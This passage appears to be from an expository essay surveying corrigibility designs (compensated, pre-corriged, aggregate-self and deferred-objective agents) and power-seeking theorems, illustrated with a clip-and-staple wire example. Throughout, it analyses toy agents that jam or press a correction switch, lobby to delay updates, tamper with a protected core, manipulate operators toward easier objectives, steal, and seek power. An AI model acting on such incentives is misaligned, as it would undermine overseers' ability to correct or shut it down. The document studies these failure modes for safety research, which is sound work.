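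The second property doesn't rule out all manipulation. In one version of the factory, if the agent keeps making petrol cars after an update, people conclude that it is faulty and, usually after three steps, disable its petrol machinery by force. The real agent obeys the update and is never attacked, but V_p(x) describes an agent that ignores the update and is attacked, which lowers the compensation. When its lobbying power is moderate, the real agent therefore lobbies to delay the update. An earlier design had a similar fault, since it gave the agent a reason to stop its operators from using bombs if the button failed.

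Holtman says these agents have a kind of bureaucratic blindness, like an agency that keeps awarding grants under a discredited policy until the policy changes. Just before the update, one simulated agent interrupts production to install petrol machinery that it never uses. To keep the agent adaptable, Holtman adds penalties to the payload for losing the ability to serve a wide range of possible later payloads. People can adjust these penalties through the terminal, so they don't have to get them right at the start.

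The 2020 model assumes that nothing can damage the core that holds the container function. For a real factory, Holtman suggests surrounding the core with a five-metre safety zone and penalising the agent if its sensors detect anything inside. This protection depends on the agent's forecasts. In one thought experiment, the agent wrongly predicts that a robot painted with pink polka dots probably won't set off the sensors, and sends it in to tamper with the core. Holtman also calls the mathematics of safe sub-agents "still largely open", and notes that in some competitive situations an agent can win by creating a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

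### Why one result is negative and the other positive

The negative and positive results differ in what the compensation covers and in whether the designer has added anything to u.

| What the agent might give up | Three-step compensation | Correction from 2019 | The same correction with a penalty in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of its code that contains v | Covers the loss | Doesn't cover the loss | Doesn't cover the loss |
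| Equipment that v needs | Covers the loss | Covers the loss | Agent pays to keep a minimum |
| A stop function in a sub-agent whose output v scores | Covers the loss | Covers the loss | Agent pays to keep it if v's prospects would fall below the minimum |
| A stop function in a sub-agent whose output v ignores | No loss under v | No loss under v | No loss under v |

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* attributes part of the negative result to a model in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function. Such an agent has no reason to guard that function, so the criticism applies to the first row. It doesn't apply to the next two, because the new model reproduces both failures until the designer adds the penalty. With the penalty, the agent no longer maximises u alone before the switch, and the paper counts the fifth desideratum as met only by allowing for this difference.

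## Giving the coming objective some weight in advance

Even with Holtman's penalties, a compensated agent will give up anything v needs above a set minimum in exchange for even the smallest gain in u. Anyone who knows that the switch from u to v is due can profit from this.

### Trades that exploit a planned change

Armstrong gives the example of a loan. An agent maximises u today and will maximise v tomorrow, and everybody knows it. Someone asks to borrow £1,000,000 and promises to repay three times as much tomorrow if the agent is still a u-maximiser. The agent accepts because a true u-maximiser would. The next day it is a v-maximiser, so the borrower owes it nothing.

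In *Less exploitable value-updating agent*, Armstrong credits Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, with a version that uses ordinary trade. Suppose the wire agent also owns 10 staples. Before midnight it has no use for staples, so it sells all 10 to a trader for one clip. After the switch it has no use for clips, so it sells the clip back for one staple, which leaves the trader with a net gain of nine staples.

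The loan is the same kind of bad bet as the businessperson's deal. An agent that judged by u, estimated the odds accurately and couldn't block the change would spend the money on clips today if its chance of remaining a u-maximiser were below one in three. The trade, by contrast, works on any agent that wants only clips today and only staples tomorrow, however good its forecasts are.

Armstrong concedes that some exploitability may be inevitable when a utility function changes. Pettigrew goes further and denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little for that ticket instead of taking a free one for *In the Heights*. In the afternoon your preference reverses and you pay again to swap, ending up with the ticket you could have had for free. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would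 have avoided this loss, but if the morning had been your only chance to choose, you would have chosen badly by your actual morning preferences. No alternative set of preferences does better in every case, and you have no reason to expect the particular series of offers that costs you money.

The last point is weaker for an artificial agent whose switch has been announced, because traders can prepare their offers in advance. And a designer who wants wire or staples available after midnight has lost them whether or not the agent was irrational.

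### Valuing resources without valuing staples

If the designer adds v to u before the switch, the agent may start making staples early. Armstrong wanted an agent that saves resources for v without yet pursuing it. The first attempt, in *Less exploitable value-updating agent*, gives the agent the utility function u + Xv, where X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent learns X at the end of the first day.

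In Armstrong's example, u scores changes in the number of clips and v scores changes in the number of staples. The first five clips and the first five staples made or destroyed count for one point each, and any beyond that count for half a point each. The agent has £10, and a machine makes or destroys one item for £1. The agent immediately spends £5 on clips, waits to learn X, and then spends the other £5 on making or destroying staples. It scores 10, whereas spending everything on clips would score 7.5.

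The agent saves money only because the returns diminish. If every item counted for a full point, buying 10 clips at once would also score 10, and even a tiny risk of the machine breaking down would make the agent buy them. The example still works if v is not perfectly symmetric. If the returns from destroying staples diminished after four instead of five, the agent would spend its money in the same way and expect 9.75 points.

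This agent won't give away resources for nothing, but it accepts some odd deals. On the first day, it would let every staple in the world be destroyed in exchange for one extra clip, because until it learns X, it considers the loss of the staples as likely to be good as bad.

Armstrong's *pre-corriged agent* extends the idea to any set of possible coming objectives. Before the switch it has the utility function

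u + C · Σ Q(v) · v, summed over the possible coming objectives v,

where

Q(v) = (P(v) + P(−v)) / 2.

P(v) is the agent's probability that v will be its next objective, and −v is the objective that reverses all of v's preferences. The constant C sets how much the agent cares about preparing for the change compared with pursuing u.

Because Q gives v and −v equal weight, the sum cancels for a staple made today, which has an even chance of counting for or against the agent. It doesn't cancel for wire, because the agent expects to learn which objective it has before using the wire. The agent therefore saves materials but doesn't make staples. If Q instead gave all its weight to v, a staple made today would be worth C points, and for any C above 1 the agent would make staples rather than clips.

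In the wire problem, suppose v counts staples and Q(v) = Q(−v) = 1/2. Under v, the agent could make 12 staples from the wire it has kept. Under −v, it would do best to make none. Scoring u in the futures where the objective stays the same and the second term in those where it changes gives

keep: 12 + C · (½ · 12 + ½ · 0) = 12 + 6C

convert: 13 + C · 0 = 13.

The agent keeps its wire once C exceeds 1/6. This calculation counts the wire separately in each kind of future. If the composite function still governed the agent after midnight, clips and staples would compete for the same wire, and the agent would keep its wire only if C exceeded 7/6.

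A small C doesn't protect the agent from every bad deal. Suppose someone offers to borrow all 12 units of wire and return 36 tomorrow, but only if the agent still wants clips. By the first calculation, lending is worth 36 and keeping is worth 12 + 6C, so the agent refuses only if C is above 4. Armstrong intends the new term mainly to stop the trades, and suggests that other methods might deal with such loans.

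Armstrong also admits a weakness in the symmetry. Q can be very different from P, and in the worst case an objective with no chance of being chosen gets a weight of one half. If the wire agent were certain to want staples after midnight, half of its preparation would still be for the objective of having fewer of them. Armstrong thinks this may not matter much in practice and compares the agent to an investor who wants long-term stock options but has no interest in owning stocks yet. Other people want stocks, so the investor would be foolish to trade them far from the market price. The wire agent likewise has a reason not to sell 10 staples for one clip if someone else would give it wire for the staples.

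If the objective will change more than once, the designer builds the function backwards, starting from the last change. Between the first and second changes, the agent will have a composite function like the one above. Before the first change, it uses a probability distribution over the possible composites to form a composite of composites. The agent is compensated whenever people change u, and also whenever it revises P in a way that changes the composite. Without the second kind of compensation, it could gain by steering its own beliefs about what it will want next.

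### Improvements by both objectives

Another of Armstrong's repairs uses the compensated agent, A, as a baseline. A currently maximises u and has probability pᵢ of switching to each objective vᵢ at midnight. The modified agent, B, may depart from what A would do if the result is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it raises either E(u) or E(Σ pᵢvᵢ) without lowering the other. The sum Σ pᵢvᵢ is the average of the coming objectives, weighted by their probabilities.

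Armstrong describes two versions. In the first, B maximises u without lowering E(Σ pᵢvᵢ) below what A would achieve. In the second, B maximises E(Σ pᵢvᵢ) without lowering E(u) below what A would achieve.

A commenter objected that if A already maximises u, any different action by B must lower u, unless two actions happen to tie. Armstrong replied that A maximises u as if its objective will never change, whereas B uses the true probability of a change. Suppose u increases with each ruby deposited in a bank. A collects rubies until it can't carry any more and may still be holding them when its objective changes. B hurries to the bank before the change. It therefore scores higher than A on u, and can use some of the time it has gained to look for the sapphires it will soon want.

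The same thing happens with wire. Given the choice between keeping its wire and converting it, A converts it. If the switch has a 0.5 chance of happening and the machine stands idle afterward, A can really expect 6.5 clips and no staples. Now suppose B can divide its wire, and rushing wastes a sixth of whatever it uses before midnight. B immediately turns 1.5 units into 1.25 clips and keeps the other 10.5 units. It can expect 1.25 + 0.5 × 10.5 = 6.5 clips, the same as A, and also 0.5 × 10.5 = 5.25 staples.

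The first version is worse, because B jams the switch. A would have converted its wire and left no staples, so the limit on harming v rules nothing out, and B can maximise clips at the true odds. Jamming guarantees at least 11 clips, while rushing to use all its wire makes only 10. Compensation at midnight doesn't prevent this, because B no longer plans as though the switch will fail. If A had kept its wire, B would have had to preserve an expected 6 staples and could not have jammed the switch. The limit therefore prevents jamming only when A would have left something for v.

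The choice of version determines which of the possible improvements the agent makes. A commenter proposed a third version, which requires the outcome to be at least as good as under A by both standards and then maximises a simple combination of the two scores, such as their sum or product. The first two versions need no exchange rate between clips and staples, but a sum does. With a product, the choice doesn't depend on the size of v's unit, but it does depend on v's zero point. If there are several possible coming objectives, even the first two versions have to put them on a common scale to average them.

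### Averaging over present and future selves

Pettigrew developed a more general rule for people whose values may change. The decision-maker uses present beliefs about the world, but scores each possible future by a weighted average of the utilities that past, present and future selves would assign to it:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · Σ αₛ,ᵢ · Uₛ,ᵢ(a).

The first sum is over possible states s, and the second is over the selves i that exist in that state. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is the utility that self i assigns to the result of action a, and the weights αₛ,ᵢ for each state sum to one.

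Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

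The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, applies this rule to artificial agents. An AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1 point. If it keeps its objective, it will make 500 more. If it accepts a new one, it will make 500 staples and value each at 10 points. By its present objective, keeping that objective scores 1,000 and switching scores 500, so the AI resists the change. If it gives its present and future selves equal weight, keeping still scores 1,000, but switching scores (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so it accepts.

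Goldstein says the approach works if the AI trusts its operators to install the objective they promise, and if they can offer one that gives more utility for comparable work. He calls the second condition *sweetening* and suggests starting an AI with a fairly dull utility function to leave room for better ones. He also assumes that the later AI gives no weight to its past objectives, since doing so would limit how far people could change its objectives.

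The wire problem shows how much sweetening the rule needs. With equal weights on the selves before and after midnight, and s points for each staple, the scores are:

| First action | Expected score | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Keep | 6 + 3s | 9 | 12 | 36 |
| Jam | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Press | 5.5s | 5.5 | 11 | 55 |

When a staple counts for as much as a clip, the agent jams the switch. When a staple is worth 2 points, it keeps the wire, and when a staple is worth 10, it presses the switch. It behaves well only when s, the number of points per staple, is between 5/3 and 12/5. Both limits are twice those for the uncompensated switch-conditional agent, because the coming objective has only half the weight.

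In return for that sensitivity, the agent bets sensibly, because it uses the true chance of the switch. If the switch were 99% likely and s were 2, it would value keeping the wire at 12 and lending it for a threefold return at 0.36. Unlike the compensated agent, it also refuses to convert.

### Sweeter objectives and reward hacking

An agent that would score more points under a new objective has a reason to obtain it, like the hedonistic agent that could rewrite its own score. Goldstein calls this *reward hacking*. If only people can edit the AI's utility function, it may manipulate them into doing so. It also has a reason to influence which objective they choose. If the wire agent could get tacks at 5 points each instead of staples at 2, its average score for a guaranteed switch would rise from 12 to 30, so it would lobby for tacks, whereas a compensated agent would gain nothing by doing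 so.

Pettigrew faces the same problem with human careers and calls it the Stoic objection. Suppose someone living under an oppressive government can campaign for reform or learn to like things as they are. Past, present and future selves have equal weight. They all give the reformed society 2 points and the present society 1 point, except that a future self who has learned to like the present society gives it k points. Campaigning scores 2 and conforming scores (1 + 1 + k)/3, so under the rule one should conform whenever k is above 4. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous in some cases, and suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. Only values that bear on the decision should count towards the distance.

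Goldstein turns this suggestion into a penalty on sweetening. The designer can choose the weight on the future self so that the AI is exactly indifferent to switching. If that weight is w, the example requires

500(1 − w) + 5,000w = 1,000,

so w is 1/9. If each staple were worth 100 points, w would be 1/99. Goldstein also gives a condition for cases in which actions only make a change more or less likely.

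Such a weight works much like a compensation term and has the same drawbacks. A fixed weight goes out of date, and one that the AI recalculates rises to offset any loss of staples, so the AI again has no reason to protect what it will need for v. Exact indifference removes the aggregate rule's advantage over compensation.

Goldstein's other penalty is on effort. The AI scores actions that take little effort by the average over its selves, and actions that take a lot by its present utility function alone. It would then accept a new objective when people offered one, but would not spend much computation on obtaining one. People could encourage or discourage a change by making it easier or harder. Looking for a loophole in the penalty would itself take effort, which Goldstein counts as an advantage over a direct ban on manipulation.

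The penalty doesn't help if the AI can easily rewrite itself. It also doesn't stop what Goldstein calls low-grade manipulation, in which the AI takes many innocent-looking actions that each make a better objective slightly more likely. Goldstein suggests combining the two penalties, so that the possible gain is too small to justify even a little manipulation. A chain of easy actions can also amount to a difficult one, so the AI may judge the steps by one standard and the whole by another. To fix this, Goldstein proposes setting a threshold for each period and adding the thresholds together when judging a longer plan.

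In comments on the draft, Holtman asked how anyone would measure effort. Goldstein suggested counting either the computation an action uses or the basic actions it contains, and called both ideas sketchy. Holtman also disputed the comparison with indifference methods, which Goldstein had presented as piecemeal, suited to shutdown but needing new adjustments for every other change of goal. Holtman replied that this limitation is specific to the mathematics of Soares and colleagues, and that later indifference designs handle repeated changes. Holtman is right, since the container design accepts any number of new payloads. Goldstein's approach still has the advantage of giving the agent some reason to care about v before the switch.

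### A common scale for u and v

All of these weights depend on how the designer measures u and v. Doubling every value of v has the same effect on the pre-corriged agent as doubling C. Pettigrew shows that the aggregate rule requires fixing the zero point as well as the size of the unit, because an action can affect which selves will exist.

With equal weights and 2 points for each staple, the wire agent keeps its wire. Adding 10 points to v in every outcome doesn't change what the agent does after midnight, but it makes the agent press. The score for pressing rises by 5, from 11 to 16, while the score for keeping rises by only 2.5, from 12 to 14.5, because keeping leads to a v-maximiser only half the time. If the designer subtracts 10 points instead, the score for keeping falls to 9.5 and the agent jams. The pre-corriged agent avoids this fault because the opposite constant in −v cancels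 any constant added to v.

Pettigrew looks for a way to set both the unit and the zero of a person's utility scale. One idea, which Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, is to use two outcomes whose value hasn't changed as fixed points. Aneri's liking for chocolate and vanilla ice cream can't supply these points, even if she thinks it hasn't changed, because a complete outcome also specifies her job, and she values every such outcome differently once she has joined the police. The difference in value between the two flavours may have stayed the same, but that fixes only the unit.

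Pettigrew's own solution is to match intervals. Aneri might judge that her liking for a life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream has changed by as much as the gap she used to feel between that life and the same life with vanilla. This places her new utility for one outcome on her old scale. A second such judgement, about a different outcome, fixes the whole scale. The method works only if a person can compare changes in their own desires. A designer who writes u and v as two separate counts has no such judgements to use.

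*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) questions whether weights on different selves can be separated from a person's present utility function. In its example, Bob might become a happy conspiracy theorist, and the paper suggests that his present utility function should already include how much he would want that future self's happiness to count. It also warns against trusting a future self's assessment if someone may have unduly influenced that self. The objection about separate weights applies less to the wire agent, because a function that only counts clips doesn't specify how much a future staple-maker's goals should count. The warning about influence applies directly, since an agent that can influence its operators can help produce the future self whose opinion it then counts.

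## An objective settled by a fact the agent cannot influence

The designs so far give the agent an objective at the start. A designer can instead give it a *deferred objective*, which tells the agent only where to find its objective. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to "maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope". The AI can't see inside the envelope, but it can assign probabilities to hypotheses about its contents. Because the final goal never changes, the agent has no old objective to defend.

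*Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of this part of the book, compares such an AI to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The helper acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose the fact selects one of several utility functions V₁, V₂ and so on, and the agent can't affect their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The agent takes a first action a, learns the fact, and then picks a later action b from those that a has left open. The first action is worth

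Σ pᵢ · max Vᵢ(a, b), taking the best available b separately for each i.

If the agent has to pick b before it learns the fact, the first action is worth only

max Σ pᵢ · Vᵢ(a, b), taking one b for all the candidates together.

The first amount is never smaller than the second, because an agent that knows the fact can still pick the b it would have picked without knowing it. The difference between the two amounts is the most utility the agent would give up to learn the fact before picking b.

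In the wire problem, suppose a sealed order, already written, names clips or staples with equal probability. The agent can't jam or press anything. Keeping the wire is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, and making clips now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent had to use its wire before midnight, guessing would be worth 5 and reading the order first would be worth 10, so it would give up as many as 5 finished items to read the order early.

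This agent makes the same calculation as the switch-conditional agent, which behaved well only within a narrow range of exchange rates because it could reach the switch. Here, if a staple counts for s points, keeping the wire is worth 6 + 6s and clipping now is worth 5, so the agent keeps its wire for every positive s. The exchange rate matters only when the agent must give up one product to get more of the other. For example, converting the wire into the machine that makes 13 clips and no staples is worth 6.5, so the agent would do it only if s were below 1/12. The agent also bets at the true odds, because its formula doesn't alter the probabilities.

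### An agent that wants only means

Armstrong used a deferred objective to describe an agent that does nothing but gather resources. The agent will want to maximise u if it makes a certain observation and −u if it doesn't. The observation has a 50% chance of happening, and the agent cannot influence it. Armstrong suggests using a cosmological fact about a distant galaxy that the agent will learn in the future.

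If u counts clips, an agent that ends up with −u wants as few clips as possible. Clipping now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Keeping the wire is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, because the agent will make 12 clips under u and none under −u. In general, if M is the most u the agent could later bring about and m is the least, its position is worth

½ · M + ½ · (−m) = ½ · (M − m).

The agent cares about the distance between M and m, the extremes it could reach. An irreversible change that adds the same amount to both makes no difference to it, so it is neutral about clips made today only if it can't later destroy them. Suppose a locked warehouse holds 100 clips. Without the key, the agent can finish with anything from 100 to 112 clips, which is worth 6. With the key, it could melt the stock, so the range runs from 0 to 112 and is worth 56. It would also want other people to put more clips in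 a warehouse it could open, because that would raise M without raising m.

Armstrong makes a related point by imagining a committee that sets the proper number of paperclips in the world. The agent would try desperately to become the committee's president, but wouldn't much care about presiding over the equivalent committee for staples, so what it treats as a resource still depends on u.

To get a purer resource gatherer, Armstrong spreads the probability over many kinds of utility function, with P(u) = P(−u) for each of them. Suppose the wire agent will want more clips, fewer clips, more staples or fewer staples, each with a probability of one quarter. Its first actions are then worth the following:

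| First action | More or fewer clips | More or fewer clips or staples |
|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | 6 | 6 |
| Convert | 6.5 | 3.25 |

The agent concerned only with clips converts its wire, since it has no use for staples, while the one with broader uncertainty keeps it. Armstrong warns that a long list of functions does not help if they are all slight variations on u. He suggests weighting functions by their simplicity. Complicated combinations of clips and staples then count for little, but this does no harm, because the simple functions already give the agent a reason to preserve its power over both.

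Armstrong hoped that the resource gatherer could be used to measure how much power other agents accumulate. He also considered building an agent that pursues its own goal while doing as badly as possible by the resource gatherer's standard, and he later added a similar term to u to make the pre-corriged agent.

A commenter objected that an agent "completely ignorant" of its future utility would need an *improper prior*, meaning a set of weights that can't add up to one, because equal positive weights on infinitely many functions have no finite total. With a proper prior, the agent maximises an average, and its best action depends on the prior. The objection rules out a resource gatherer with no particular bias, but it doesn't affect the symmetry between u and −u, which holds when each has a weight of one half. The designer therefore has to choose the weights and the units. For example, if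 the agent with four possible aims is offered either a machine that makes only clips or one that makes only staples, with equal output, doubling the points for staples is enough to decide which it takes.

### Larger menus and uncertain tastes

Economists had studied the same preference in people. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), Kreps considers someone who chooses a set of options today and will pick one item from it later. The person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every set at least as good as each of its subsets.

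A person who knew their later tastes would value a menu at the value of its best item. Combining two menus would then be worth no more than the better of the two. Kreps allows the combined menu to be strictly better than either, and proves that such a person chooses as if "uncertain about future tastes". Sadowski writes the representation as

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max uₛ(x), taking the best item x in the menu A for each taste s,

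where μ(s) is the weight on taste s. This is the formula for the sealed order, with tastes in place of candidate objectives. For the wire agent awaiting its order, a menu of 12 clips is worth 6, a menu of 12 staples is worth 6, and a menu with both is worth 12.

Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard versions of the formula can't separate tastes from beliefs. Each weight appears only multiplied by a utility, so an agent that gives clips and staples equal probability and one point each ranks menus exactly like an agent that gives staples a probability of 1/4 and 2 points, and clips a probability of 3/4 and 2/3 of a point. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, recover both the probabilities and the utilities by adding data on what people later choose. Someone who is unsure whether they will want salad or steak may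 prefer a menu with both, and how often they later order steak is evidence about the probabilities. Their model also covers people who overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have.

### An unsure agent and an unsure observer

An agent that doesn't know its own aim has a reason to keep its options open. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns a different case, in which the agent knows what it wants and an outside observer doesn't. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, agents with widely different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

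An agent's uncertainty about its own aim and an observer's uncertainty about that aim can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose an agent's aim is clips, staples or tacks, with equal probability. It can keep 12 units of wire, or convert them into a machine that makes 13 clips or 13 staples but no tacks. If the agent will learn its aim only tomorrow, keeping the wire is worth 12 and converting it is worth (13 + 13 + 0)/3, or about 8.7, so it is certain to keep the wire. If the agent already knows its aim and only the observer doesn't, it converts the wire when the aim is clips or staples, which is two cases out of three. The predictions differ because the unsure agent averages how much it would gain or lose under each aim, while the observer counts only how often each action is best.

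A well-known definition of power by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues uses the unsure agent's average. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad sets out their formula for the power of a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is an uncertain reward function, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from s if it knew R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Apart from these adjustments, the formula gives the value an agent would place on arriving in s just before learning its objective. Armstrong's agent is designed to maximise something close to this value, while an agent with a known objective may or may not pursue it.

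### Desires drawn at random

Gallow analyzes an imagined agent, Sia, from the observer's point of view. Sia's desires assign a number to every possible world, and Gallow treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions. The observer expects the same average desire for every world, the probabilities are symmetric around that average, and learning how much Sia likes one world tells the observer nothing about how much it likes any other.

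Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer any one plan to another as the reverse. This is Armstrong's cancellation again. Every set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, and the mirror image reverses the preference. But with three or more plans, they needn't all have the same chance of being the best. If the desires also follow a common bell curve, the spread of a plan's possible expected utility is proportional to

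√(Σ P(w)²), summed over the worlds w that the plan might bring about.

A plan with one certain result gives 1, and a plan with two equally likely results gives about 0.71. Averaging over several worlds pulls the total towards the middle, so a plan that leaves less to chance is more likely to come out either best or worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three plans that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. Each of n plans has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, so none can be ruled out.

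Sia also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which Sia sees a new prize each day and must either take it, ending the game, or wait. With ten prizes and identically distributed desires, the first prize is the favourite only one time in ten, so Sia usually waits. The same tendency can lead Sia to choose danger over safety. In another game, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible plans, a Sia that commits to a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play.

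Gallow concludes that random desires create no general bias towards resources or technology. In comments on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader replied that comparing plans in pairs can't support this. The reader proposed a world in which an agent makes a million small changes, and can use its first move to get technology that makes every later change ten times as large. Nearly all the best plans could begin with the technology, even if any given plan with it is no more likely to be preferred than any given plan without it. Gallow answered that plans that open up more choices are more numerous but often leave more to chance, which creates two opposing biases, and didn't know which was stronger. The reader then specified a fully predictable world with the same number of choices either way, so that neither bias applied.

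The reader is right about the comparison. In the prize game, any particular later prize is no more likely to be better than the first prize than to be worse. But in most cases, the agent's favourite prize is still one it has to wait for.

Gallow's conclusion also depends heavily on how the desires vary. In the same exchange, Gallow says that the place to object is the model's probability distribution over desires. If desires for different worlds are independent, an agent that loves 12 clips may hate 11, so a little extra wire has no predictable value. Suppose clipping now leads to one final world and keeping the wire leads to a choice of two. With independent and identically distributed desires, an observer should expect the agent to keep its wire two times in three. If the agent's desires depend only on the number of clips, and it wants either as many or as few as possible, it is certain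 to keep the wire.

### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the independence assumption and lets an agent's utilities come from any distribution that treats the outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions, and almost never makes the agent value all outcomes equally. Tarsney then compares positions by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent could bring about from each.

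If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to that agent. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger. These results cover much of what people mean by power. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed, so survival rarely removes a lottery. Free information doesn't remove any either, since the agent can ignore it.

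Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger position if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and more likely if the copy lies strictly inside. With whole units, kept wire can become any of 91 combinations of clips and staples, while the clip machine can produce only 14 different totals. By this measure, keeping the wire gives at least as much power as converting it. Yet the agent that will want either more or fewer clips converts the wire, because its possible aims are not symmetric across the outcomes.

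Tarsney proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions. Take four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice and leave the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. The best result in each position depends on what the agent is like:

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
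|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who doesn't know which agent is more likely can't predict the choice. An agent unsure of its own aim doesn't have this problem, because it needs a prior to act at all. If it gives the two rows equal weight, both positions are worth 2/3, and even the slightest change in the weights makes one position better. The commenter made this point to Armstrong about complete ignorance.

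The gaps in the ranking matter less when one option offers nearly absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty). Tarsney shows that almost every expected-utility maximiser would find such power attractive, and that some would take large risks to get it. The results are much less predictive in a world where many parties hold power and pursuing more of it is dangerous.

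### Power and everything else an agent values

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often treat as one: that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

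Thorstad also challenges the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which show that, for most ways of reassigning rewards among states, an agent does better by keeping more options open, so it tends to avoid a shutdown state that it can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can't leave. If the number of options matters most, most agents will go there, and people have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that all the dream states are much the same, then counting options is also a poor way to predict whether they will avoid shutdown.

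Whether an agent unsure of its aim prefers a larger Dreamland depends on its prior. If each candidate function gives every dream state the same value, a thousand dream states are worth no more than one. But if the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n states has an expected value of n/(n + 1). One dream state is then worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9, so the agent prefers a larger Dreamland. Armstrong's preference for simple functions should mostly prevent this, because a simple function will usually give nearly identical states similar values.

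Thorstad's last objection is that reassigned rewards don't motivate anyone. An agent acts on its own values, and we can predict little about what it will do from the number of other values it might have had. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her isn't likely to rob her just because there are many more ways to harm her. This objection is strong against an observer who only counts possible goals, particularly if training has shaped the agent's values. It fails against Armstrong's agent, because the alternatives are its candidate objectives and it gives weight to all of them when it decides.

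The symmetry also removes the kind of scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Suppose that u gives a point for each clip and deducts 20 for theft, and that the wire agent could steal another 12 units. An agent that knew it wanted u would not steal, because it would score 24 − 20 = 4 by stealing and 12 by using only its own wire. Under −u, theft earns 20 points. For an agent equally likely to end up wanting u or −u, stealing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 and not stealing is worth 6, so it steals.

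An envelope agent need not have this fault. Suppose the order will be for either clips or staples, and both candidate functions deduct 20 points for theft. Stealing the other wire is then worth 4 points and not stealing is worth 12, so the agent leaves it alone without knowing which product it will want. The agent is guided by whatever the candidates agree on before the envelope is opened, so a designer can put a prohibition into every candidate and leave the rest of the objective uncertain.

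## An objective settled by an event the agent can influence

If people seal an order in an envelope before an agent starts work, the agent can find out what the order says but can't change it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the order itself and choose one that is easy to carry out. Human answers, input fields and buttons are like the order that hasn't been written yet, because an agent that can reach them can affect what they specify.

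### Weighting objectives by the agent's history

A *value learner* doesn't know its utility function at the start and treats its experience as evidence about what the function is. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the design as an alternative to reinforcement learning, because maximising reward is not a human goal. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent looks through every history h (a sequence of actions and observations) that it might bring about. It picks the action a that maximises

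Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h).

The first sum is over histories and the second is over the candidate utility functions. The designer supplies P(U | h), a rule that gives the probability of each function after each history.

An action can raise this total by producing better results under the candidate functions, or by producing a history that gives more weight to a function that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the wire agent's designer treats the midnight switch as conclusive, giving clips a probability of 1 if the switch is not pressed and staples a probability of 1 if it is. The formula then reduces to the switch-conditional utility, so the agent again jams or presses the switch unless clips and staples count roughly equally.

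Such an agent is coherent, because the inner sum gives one number for each history and the agent therefore has a single fixed utility function. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this function alone whether the agent can steer its own learning, so they assess the learning rule instead.

### Cake or death

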